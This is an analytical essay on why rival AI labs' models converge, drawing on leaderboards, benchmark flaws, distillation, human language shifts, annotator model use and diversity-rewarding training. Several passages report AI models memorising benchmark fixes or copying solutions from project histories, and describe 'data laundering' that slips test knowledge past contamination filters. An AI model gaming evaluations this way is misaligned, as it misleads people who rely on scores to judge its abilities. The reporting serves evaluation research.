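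Luck affects whether the ranking is fair, but real differences between versions matter more for similarity because they determine what a lab releases. LMArena agrees that its site helps labs find their best models and considers this a benefit. But if several labs use the site to choose their releases, they all select for the same voters' tastes.

Part of that taste is for style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), LMArena's own analysis, found that answer length had by far the strongest association with winning. Headings, lists, bold text and a positive tone were also associated with winning, while emojis had a slight negative association. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These are correlations, and cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. LMSYS (2024) reported that when the organisers first adjusted the ranking for length and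 layout, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the organisers described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It dropped from second to fifth place after the adjustment for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The organisers then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. A lab can therefore tailor a model to the voters without giving it to users, and the leaderboard then has less effect on the similarity between the models people use.

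Labs also receive prompts from LMArena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the site.

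The open-weight models that Qiu and colleagues studied diverged in length, the style feature most strongly associated with winning. We might expect them to converge in length if voters' taste were the main influence on style, so other influences must have been at least as strong for these models.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models with the same score can behave very differently. If each solves 80% of the tasks in a test, they may fail the same tasks, or they may fail entirely different ones, so that their results differ on 40% of the test. Even when both solve a task, their programs can differ in structure, speed and readability. A narrowing gap in scores is therefore weak evidence that the models are converging.

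A flawed test can force models' solutions to match more closely. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. One test accepted only solutions with a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A model could pass by guessing the name or remembering the original fix, but an equally good function with another name would fail.

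These strict tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark. Training or selecting models for higher scores on them favours models that reproduce the original programmer's choices. If several labs do this, their models' code will become more alike in ways unrelated to quality.

### Why do rival models fail on the same science questions?

We learn more from shared failures than from equal scores, but shared failures don't identify a cause. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions based on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They measured the accuracy of GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each type of research task. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' accuracies was above 0.8. All four models also made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions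 about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials.

Four models with nothing in common could have similar accuracy profiles simply because some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-5 was right on 85% of questions about planning the synthesis of a molecule but only 23% of those about working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. Specialists also find some of the benchmark's tasks practically impossible without software. If every question were equally hard and four independent models were each right 70% of the time, all four would be wrong together on an average of about 0.2 of a question out of 22, but uneven difficulty makes shared failures more common.

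Song and colleagues suggest that the shared weaknesses "plausibly" come from similar pretraining data and objectives. Shared benchmarks may also contribute, because labs that train for the same popular tests may neglect the same skills. Distillation could also explain the weaknesses, as could questions with a tempting wrong answer. The study compares models mostly from a single year and includes no human answers, which would help to separate these explanations.

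Researchers could give the questions to chemists who work without software. If the chemists made the same mistakes as the models, the questions would probably be the cause. To test the effect of benchmarks, researchers could track the models' errors on skills that a popular new benchmark covers and on equally difficult skills that it doesn't. If the errors became more alike only on the covered skills, that would suggest the benchmark was the cause.

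### What replaced SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became standard in announcements of new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competing for small leads on it. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores that month because tests were flawed and models had memorised fixes, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals' models look better than they are.

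The new test gave labs plenty of room to improve. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the best models score about 23% on its public tasks, compared with more than 70% on the older test. To reduce the risk of leaks, its designers used private code and public projects with licences that make commercial reuse difficult. The test also spread beyond OpenAI to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which used it to track progress in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

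The best score on the public tasks rose by an average of about 7 points a month to reach 80.3% in eight months, compared with gains of 1 point a month at the end of the older test's life. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Since the best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, the broken tasks it passed must have made up at least 8% to 14% of the total. Some broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, while others had overly strict tests that required details missing from the description.

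OpenAI named no replacement, and there doesn't seem to be a single agreed successor. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE test in its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had been copying solutions from the projects' histories. After the switch, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, overtaking Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. GPT-5.5 had not changed, so the gap between the two labs shifted entirely because of the choice of test.

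Other new tests also compete for attention. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* measures how well models explain, test and reorganise code, but the projects in its first set of questions come from SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, but its ten tasks are too few to separate similar models reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also still lists the old test, with the label "Flawed".

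### Does the pressure compound?

A fixed test can keep narrowing a gap, as raters with a shared taste can. Suppose two labs' models differ by 40 points on each of ten skills, and a popular test covers two of them. Both labs build on their previous models and train for the test, which halves the gap on those two skills in every generation. After three generations, the gap on the tested skills is 5 points, but the average across all ten is still 33. A new test then replaces the old one for another three generations:

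| What the new test covers | What happens to the old gains | Average gap after six generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same two skills | They continue | 32 |
| Two other skills | Labs keep them | 26 |
| Two other skills | Labs lose them | 33 |

Replacing a benchmark therefore gives labs a new target but doesn't necessarily make their models less similar. Similarity spreads to the most skills when each test covers new skills and labs keep the old ones. The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro looks more like the first row, because both ask for changes to existing software projects. SWE Atlas adds tests of explaining code, which could make models more similar in a skill that the earlier tests didn't measure.

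The gap in this example shrinks because of the test and the way labs use it, although the result looks like a compounding loop. The benchmark's pull becomes a feedback loop if earlier models help to set the target, for instance when designers keep only the questions that current models fail or use a judge model to score answers. Keeping only the failed questions would direct every lab towards the same remaining weaknesses, and designers would have to choose new questions as the models improved.

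Reporting shared benchmark scores can reinforce itself even when the benchmarks' effect on models does not. As more labs report a test, it becomes more useful to buyers and a missing score looks more suspicious, so labs have a reason to keep reporting the test after it has stopped measuring much. But when all the leading models score about the same, the test does little to help a lab choose data or candidate models, so its influence on training can fade while labs continue to report it.

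The pressure toward similarity could weaken for a while if a shared benchmark has no agreed successor. Labs that relied on different private tests would choose data and candidate models by different standards, although their tests might still measure the same skills. Buyers would find it harder to compare models, so they and any lab that expects to win would have a reason to settle on another common test.

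## How do the loops strengthen one another?

The loops can strengthen one another because the output of one often becomes the input of another. Distillation can spread one lab's habits across much of the AI-written web, and it can carry knowledge of benchmark questions from a teacher model to its student. People pick up some of the words that models use often, and some paid annotators use a model to do their work, so even data that labs collect from people partly reflect earlier models. Researchers have tested several of these links separately, but mostly in small experiments or outside AI labs, so we can't say how much the links add to the similarity between labs' models.

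### One teacher's share of the web

Suppose that five labs' models each write a fifth of the AI text on the web, and that three of the labs take half of their model's behaviour from a fourth lab's model. The share of the pool that derives from this teacher is

0.2 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Half of the pool then reflects the teacher, which wrote only a fifth of it. These numbers are invented, and we have no good estimate of how much web text each lab's model writes. If each student wrote only 2% of the pool and the teacher still wrote 20%, the share reflecting the teacher would be 23%.

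Copying also changes the model of the fifth lab, which copies nobody. Suppose 30% of the teacher's answers end with a question, the other four models start at 70%, and the fifth lab takes 20% of its training mix from the pool. Without distillation, the pool average is 62% and the fifth lab's model moves from 70% to 68.4%. With distillation, the pool average is 50% and the model moves to 66%, two and a half times as far.

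Distillation makes the teacher change less. If its lab also takes 20% from the pool, its model goes from 30% to 36.4% without distillation but only to 34% with it, because more of the web then resembles the model's own output.

Distillation can also affect preference tuning. Li and colleagues found that a judge model favours students trained on its own answers, so a lab that uses its teacher as the judge may keep rewarding habits the student has already copied.

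### Benchmark skill without the test questions

A student can also learn test answers from a teacher without ever seeing the test. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They then trained a student on a separate set of medical exam questions, using both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities:

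student's loss = (1 − α) × error on the correct answers + α × mismatch with the teacher.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, an older and very small language model. It scored 73.9% on GPQA, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1. Without the teacher it scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give. Even with α at 0.1, it scored 48.5%. A filter that searches the student's training data for GPQA questions would find none. *Data Laundering* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the format of the intermediate questions may be enough to transfer the knowledge, even if their content is meaningless.

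The researchers also had each student teach a new one, through five distillations in a row:

| Student's score on GPQA (%) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities only (α = 1) | 75 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Teacher's probabilities and correct answers (α = 0.6) | 71 | 66 | 64 | 57 | 54 |

The knowledge barely faded when students learned only from their teachers. When they also learned from the correct answers to the medical questions, they lost about a tenth of their remaining advantage over guessing at each step.

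The effect would probably be weaker between leading labs. Students from the more modern Llama family scored only 30% to 39% on GPQA. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which a lab usually can't get from a rival's closed model. The experiments covered only multiple-choice tasks with small datasets.

Still, a leaked benchmark could influence labs' choice of teacher model. If one model has memorised part of a popular benchmark and students trained on its answers score higher as a result, labs that select training data by benchmark scores will tend to select those answers. Their models would then copy the teacher's other habits.

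### When people adopt models' words

New human writing can limit how far models drift only to the extent that it doesn't reflect the models' habits. Words that models favour have become more common in published text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an analysis by Kobak and colleagues of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which the use of hundreds of style words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024.

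*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found a smaller shift in news. Juzek had GPT-4.1 mini complete sentences from news stories written before ChatGPT, and listed the words it used far more often than the journalists had. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the top 20 words in each language became 15.1% more frequent on average, while a comparison set of words became 4.5% less frequent. The listed words became more frequent in 26 of the 34 languages and less frequent in the other eight.

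These writers may have used a chatbot to draft or polish their text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) supports this explanation, because the changes in 37,000 papers on language technology broadly match those a model makes when it edits human writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes that word counts also depend on topic, fashion and who is writing.

Unscripted speech is better evidence that people's own habits have changed. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. AI-associated words became about 23% more frequent on average, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Among the AI-associated words, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" and "realm" declined. They leave open whether exposure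 to AI caused the rise or whether the language was changing anyway.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They screened podcasts for spontaneous speech and kept 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. When the researchers repeated the test with false, earlier release dates, the words that ChatGPT favours most showed no comparable acceleration, which makes it less likely that these words were already spreading rapidly.

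In another experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed the pattern. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice, but not that the change lasts longer than one session.

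The podcast data also show that people can weaken the loop. After "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models began to use it less, its use fell to 15% below the estimate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. People may therefore avoid the AI habits they recognise but keep passing on the others.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training data. However, people may carry only a small amount of models' language back into that data. If a model used "delve" ten times as often as people once did (an invented figure), a 44% rise in human use would have the same effect on the word's frequency as replacing about 5% of human text with the model's output. But even an influence of this size could appear in every lab's new human data, including private data that would otherwise help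 keep the labs' models different.

### When annotators use models

Labs also collect human data directly, by paying people to write or rate answers. Crowd workers began using models for such tasks soon after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a model to summarise research abstracts.

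*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate of model use was about a third on a similar task set in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In a second test, asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image reduced use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries that appeared to come from a model were more alike than the others.

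In 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms and flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for using a model. Across the study, flagged answers to one open question had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest. The survey had only about 50 people per platform, and the researchers inferred AI use from copying, pasting and respondents' own reports. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been independent people. The lower rate on Prolific doesn't establish a decline since 2023, because answering a short survey takes less effort than summarising an abstract.

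In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who collect text through crowdsourcing reported seeing answers that a model had written.

None of these studies covers the people who rate answers for AI labs. They may work under closer supervision, and choosing the better of two answers gives them less reason to use a chatbot than writing a summary does. But if raters for several labs use the same chatbot, those labs will tune their models partly towards the same preferences.

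Annotators can also adopt a model's judgement while still taking part in the labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Those shown suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 worked no faster than the others but accepted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. Using the assisted labels as the answer key raised the models' measured performance.

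This connects preference data to benchmarks. If a benchmark's designers collect labels with the help of a model's suggestions, its answer key will move towards that model's judgement, and labs that train for a higher score will move their models in the same direction.

### When text passes through several models

A person may draft a post with one chatbot and polish it with another. Each step could make the text more typical of AI writing, but a study that counts AI-written pages would count the post only once.

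*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines one step of this kind, using 86 essays that people wrote and revised in 2021. The writers' own revisions were small and changed the meaning in varied directions, while models made larger changes that moved the essays in a shared direction. Repeated editing could therefore make web text more uniform even if the share of AI-written pages stayed the same. For example, if each edit removed a hypothetical 30% of the remaining difference between two texts, three edits would leave about 34% of the original difference.

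Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied much longer chains. In the main experiment, three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and the researchers repeated this three times for each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings narrowed and was smaller than in Reddit conversations between people about the same topics. They then tried 13 kinds of change in shorter runs, mostly of 200 rounds. None reliably restored coherent variety, not even mixing models from different families.

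The researchers never retrained the models, so the study does not show change across generations. It also doesn't show that different labs' models converge. A program could still identify which model had written text from late in the conversations, and on some measures the models moved in opposite directions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualist language. A single model talking only to itself showed a similar slowdown, so the effect may not require an exchange between models.

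The study matters for later generations if labs train on such conversations. Kong and colleagues suggest that the text may have lost variety before training begins, and training could then remove more. Few web pages come from models talking at length without a topic, so this link seems more relevant to labs that generate their training data with groups of interacting models.

### How separate pulls combine

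When labs build on their previous models, several causes can each close part of the gap in the same generation. Suppose that web text closes 10% of it, distillation from a shared teacher closes 20%, and preference tuning closes 10%. These rates are invented. Each cause acts on what the others leave, so the remaining gap is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65% of its previous size. After three generations, 27% of the original gap remains, compared with 51% if distillation acts alone.

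These pulls combine, but they don't yet strengthen one another. Together they close 35% of the gap each generation, slightly less than the sum of their rates, 40%. They would strengthen one another if one cause raised another's rate. For instance, cheap distilled models could lead people to publish more AI text. If that raised the web's pull from 10% to 20%, the pulls would together close about 42% of the gap each generation instead of 35%.

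The pulls combine fully only if they act on the same habits and draw both labs towards the same target. The table compares this with two other possibilities, using the same three rates:

| How the pulls act | Gap after 1 generation (%) | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits, shared targets | 65 | 27 | 1 |
| Each pull on a separate third of the habits | 87 | 66 | 27 |
| Same habits, but each lab has a different teacher | 92 | 83 | 77 |

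In the second row, web text might affect phrasing, distillation might affect coding style, and preference tuning might affect tone. Each habit still converges, but much more slowly, because only one cause acts on it.

The third row uses the same two labs, whose models end 30% and 70% of their answers with a question, but Lab A now distils from a teacher that does so in 20% of its answers and Lab B from one that does so in 80%. The web first narrows the gap from 40 points to 36. Distillation then widens it to about 41, because the teachers are further apart than the students, and preference tuning narrows it again to about 37. Over many generations the gap settles near 31 points, where the widening from distillation balances the narrowing from the other two causes.

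Researchers who measured each effect separately would also have to avoid counting the same text twice. If a lab trains on Claude's answers that users posted online, those answers could count as both web contamination and distillation. Multiplying the two effects would then exaggerate how fast the gap closes.

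## If one lab chose differently, would it be pulled back?

If a lab stopped training on other models' output, its data would not make its models more like theirs again. But it would regain its old behaviour only if it had kept its original data, and rivals that still trained on its output would keep making their models more like its own. Commercial pressure is probably the stronger pull, because a lab that stops pays the costs alone while its rivals get some of the benefit. Labs can also train their models to give more varied answers, in some experiments without losing quality, but these experiments don't test whether rival labs' models become less alike.

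### What a lab gets back by leaving

We can test whether the labs' agreement is an attractor by seeing what happens when one lab stops using the common pool. In the two-lab example, Lab A's model started at 30 and Lab B's at 70, and each lab takes 20% of its training mix from the pool. If both labs return to their original data in every generation (Case 1), their models stay at 34 and 66. When Lab A replaces the pool data with its own, its next model returns to 30. The gap between the models rises to only 89% of its original size, because Lab B still trains on a pool that contains both models' output.

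If the labs build on their previous models (Case 2), Lab A is at about 43 and Lab B at about 57 after five generations, and 33% of the gap remains. If Lab A then stops drawing on the pool, its model stays at 43 because it inherits what earlier models absorbed. Lab B still closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation because half of the pool is Lab A's output.

In this table, any departure happens after generation 5:

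| Gap, as % of its starting size | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Lab A leaves | 80 | 89 | 89 |
| Case 2, nobody leaves | 33 | 11 | 4 |
| Case 2, Lab A leaves | 33 | 19 | 11 |
| Case 2, Lab A leaves and adds back its original data | 33 | 37 | 28 |
| Case 2, both labs leave | 33 | 33 | 33 |

In the fourth row, Lab A takes 20% of each new mix from its original data and the rest from its previous model. By generation 15 its model has almost recovered, at 31, but the gap between the labs has begun to shrink again because Lab B has followed it down to 43. Reusing original data can therefore restore a lab's own behaviour but not its distance from rivals.

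The size of this effect depends on how much of the pool the departing lab writes. If Lab A wrote 5% of it and the rest came from models like Lab B's, Lab B would close 1% of the gap per generation.

A temporary departure tests more directly for an attractor. In Case 1, if Lab A leaves for one generation and then rejoins, the labs soon return to 34 and 66. In Case 2, they converge again, but on 49.3 instead of 50, because Lab B moved while Lab A stood still.

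### Choosing different data

The calculations favour keeping an archive of original data and adding private human writing, since both give a lab something the pool can't change. But an archive doesn't cover recent events, and new private writing is expensive. The lab also loses what it could have learned from other models. In a theoretical example with four labs, Vu and colleagues found that a small or moderate share of generated text made the labs' estimates more accurate than none. The benefit was larger when the labs gave more weight to their private data, so the most distinctive labs may lose the most by leaving the pool.

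That result assumes that all the labs are trying to learn the same truth, so it applies better to chemistry than to metaphors. A lab could therefore use rivals' text for subjects where it can check the answers, and its own data for style and advice. This would keep much of the benefit, although the chemistry answers would still contain some of the rivals' phrasing.

A lab that deliberately buys or generates rivals' output can refuse it altogether by simply stopping, though it then competes with labs that still get expensive answers cheaply. AI writing in web text is harder to refuse because detectors miss much of it. If Lab A cut the share it takes from the pool from 20% to 5% in Case 2, while Lab B stayed at 20%, the gap would still shrink by 12.5% per generation. Teachers can help by limiting access to their models, but that only affects copying from those models.

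### Different raters, tests and character

A lab can stop this drift in its own model by changing its raters, even if its rivals change nothing. In the earlier example of repeated selection, people preferred answers that end with a question 60% of the time, and after 20 rounds Lab A's model ended 97% of its answers that way and Lab B's 99%. If Lab A had used raters with no preference from the start, its model would have stayed at 30%. If it had switched to them after ten rounds, its model would have stayed at 76%, because neutral raters stop the increase but don't reverse it. Lab B's model would have reached 99% in either case.

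This works only if the new raters' tastes differ from those of other labs' raters. Human raters also cost more and work more slowly than a judge model.

Private evaluations would let a lab choose its training data and which models to release by its own standards. They have almost no direct effect on other labs. Their main drawback is that buyers can't use the results to compare models, so the lab would probably still have to report public scores and might keep training to raise them. There is little direct evidence on whether labs with private tests build less similar models.

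A lab could also choose a character for its model and train it towards that. The one-word census offers some evidence that this is possible. Parikh found an average surprisal of 2.50 bits for six models that developers had tuned for a persona or user community, compared with 1.54 for 53 models from leading US labs. But much of the difference came from random variation. At the least random setting, one of these models, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the census. Some newer Claude models give unusual answers more consistently, though we don't know whether Anthropic intended this.

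Unusual answers also aren't always good. Phi-4 scored highest, and Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only it gave. Fifteen were valid, and most of the other seven didn't fit the category. For example, Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a kind of weather.

A distinctive character may also attract imitators. Suppose that in Case 2, Lab A alone pushes its model 2 points away from Lab B's in every generation. The gap settles at 10 points if Lab A still uses the pool, and at 20 if it has left. Either way, Lab B's model follows, so Lab A has to keep changing its model to stay distinct. If Lab A kept its model's character fixed, Lab B's model would slowly acquire the same one.

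### Training a model to give varied answers

Several recent methods reward variety during preference tuning. Ordinary tuning reduces it because the model gains nothing from a second good answer once it has found one that scores well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the reward with a method they call DARLING:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
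2. A classifier groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. The training program multiplies this score by a quality score from a reward model:

reward = quality × diversity.

For instance, if two of four answers make the same joke, each of those two differs from two of the other three answers and gets a diversity score of 2/3. The other two get 1. Multiplying the scores gives a strange but poor answer a low result.

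The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and compared DARLING with three alternatives. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards only quality. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward to answers that the model was unlikely to write. DivPO trains on pairs, in which the preferred answer is the most unusual of the good ones and the rejected answer is the least unusual. GPT-4o judged quality on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and the creative writing prompts of ArenaHard:

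| Llama 3.1 8B | Distinct answers per prompt | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | ArenaHard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 | 54.4 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 |

DivPO gave twice as much variety as GRPO but lost 5 to 7 points of quality. DARLING had the most variety and the best quality. The researchers suggest that looking for different answers helped the model discover better ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING again beat GRPO on both measures, giving 4.26 distinct answers per prompt compared with 2.31, and winning 80.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons compared with 73.3%. DARLING also did better than GRPO on competition mathematics, both in a single attempt and over many.

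These gains need independent confirmation. The classifier that rewarded variety was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench, the benchmark that counted distinct answers, so the model may have learned to satisfy that measure. The share of distinct four-word phrases, a separate measure, rose much less, from 92.8% with GRPO to 96.0% with DARLING. One of the paper's examples also suggests a drawback that win rates can miss. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is needed. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, but justifies every choice at length.

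Other methods try to control when variety appears. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MoDA, which gives the model a label for the mode in which it should answer, so that different labels produce different answers. An answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold, which MoDA sets for each prompt using a frozen copy of the model, so the model can't earn the reward with irrelevant answers. A simpler approach changes the preference data. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of direct preference optimisation that record two similarly good answers as a tie, so that the model doesn't have to treat one as worse.

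Making one lab's model more varied can also make it much less similar to other labs' models, even if no other lab acts. If two models each answer "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, they agree in about 90% of attempts. If Lab A's model instead divides its answers equally among five trees, including oak, agreement falls to about 20%. It stays at about 20% if Lab B's model then divides its answers equally among the same five trees.

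However, in that last case the two models have exactly the same five answers, so someone who asks each of them many times gets the same list from both. Labs that adopt the same method with the same reward model could end up this way, with models that rarely give the same answer on a single attempt but offer the same ideas overall.

Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and they argue that the original Hivemind study had no good evidence that only changes in training would help. But asking every model to be unusual can create a new consensus. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

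### Can later training change what a model learned in pretraining?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning only amplifies preferences from pretraining. Their results held when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights and when they used more random settings. If they are right, all these methods may come too late.

But the model in their experiments did learn an implausible metaphor from a few copies, and a lab that wants more variety usually doesn't need implausible answers. It can make good answers that the base model already gives occasionally more likely, which is also a form of amplification. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier and a currency.

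*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the idea that SFT always narrows a model's answers. Some models start with more variety than the target data and others with less, and fine-tuning can move either kind towards the target. If so, the narrowing that researchers usually observe depends on the model and the data, both of which a lab can choose.

DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, which share a base model, provide a larger example. Their most common answers differ in 40 of the census's 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. Because V3.2's answers vary so much, its most common answer out of eight can change by chance, so the models' settled preferences probably differ in fewer than 40 categories. DeepSeek also continued V3.2's training on a large scale, well beyond light fine-tuning.

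So later training can clearly widen a model's range of answers. It can also change which answer comes first, but this seems harder, as the fall in WizardLM-2's score suggests. A lab that wants different first answers may also have to change its pretraining data, and it will see the effect of that change only when it trains its next base model.

### Why a lab may stay when all would gain from leaving

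Even if these measures work, a lab may have good reason not to use them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a similar problem in hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank them with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

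If both firms use the algorithm, the second one has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator it would get a fresh opinion about who is best, which can be more valuable even though the evaluator is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan need two conditions for their result:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
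- The firm that chooses second does better if the other firm's ranking was less accurate.

Under these conditions, they prove that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, although both would do better if neither used it. A firm that adopts the algorithm becomes more likely to take the best candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to take the rival's loss into account.

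Two firms can be trapped into using an algorithm that lowers both their profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm earns 10 if both use their own evaluators and 9 if both use the algorithm. If only one uses the algorithm, it earns 12 and the other earns 8. A firm whose rival uses its own evaluator can raise its profit from 10 to 12 by switching to the algorithm. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would cut its profit from 9 to 8 by going back to its own evaluator. Both therefore use the algorithm and earn 9.

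For AI labs, the shared algorithm could be a public benchmark, a popular judge model or a rival's model used as a teacher. A lab that gives it up alone may end up with a weaker or more expensive model, while much of the benefit of an independent model goes to other people. In the invented example, a lab would give up the shared algorithm only if it expected the others to do so too, and even then it would be tempted to return to it.

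The original proof, however, mainly covers two firms and shows only that sharing an algorithm can cause a loss, which can be small. In one example, the hires were about 4% less valuable than with independent evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it is better for everyone. In one common model of how rankings go wrong, independence has no value, and in some cases with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

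*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms that choose selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and algorithms. This holds if no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The researchers consider this reassuring, though losing half would still be serious. If rankings are systematically biased, the loss can be larger, and without a limit on the bias there is no limit on the loss. This matters for labs because a shared judge with a consistent bias is one of the main concerns about similarity.

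The comparison with labs is also loose, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while different labs' models can recommend the same book. Labs do compete for customers, though, and customers may want something the other models don't offer.

### Does the market reward being different?

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) argues that giving different answers is an advantage when people use AI to compete with one another. Its example is the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that begins with a given letter and fits a given category, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If every player asks the same chatbot, they all give the same valid answer and score nothing.

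Six open models played a version of the game in which players who give the same answer share the point. With each model at its best single-player setting, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. But Phi-3.5 had a wider range of valid answers, and it did better than Llama 3.1 when there were more players. When players could choose between the two models, most chose Phi-3.5 once there were enough players.

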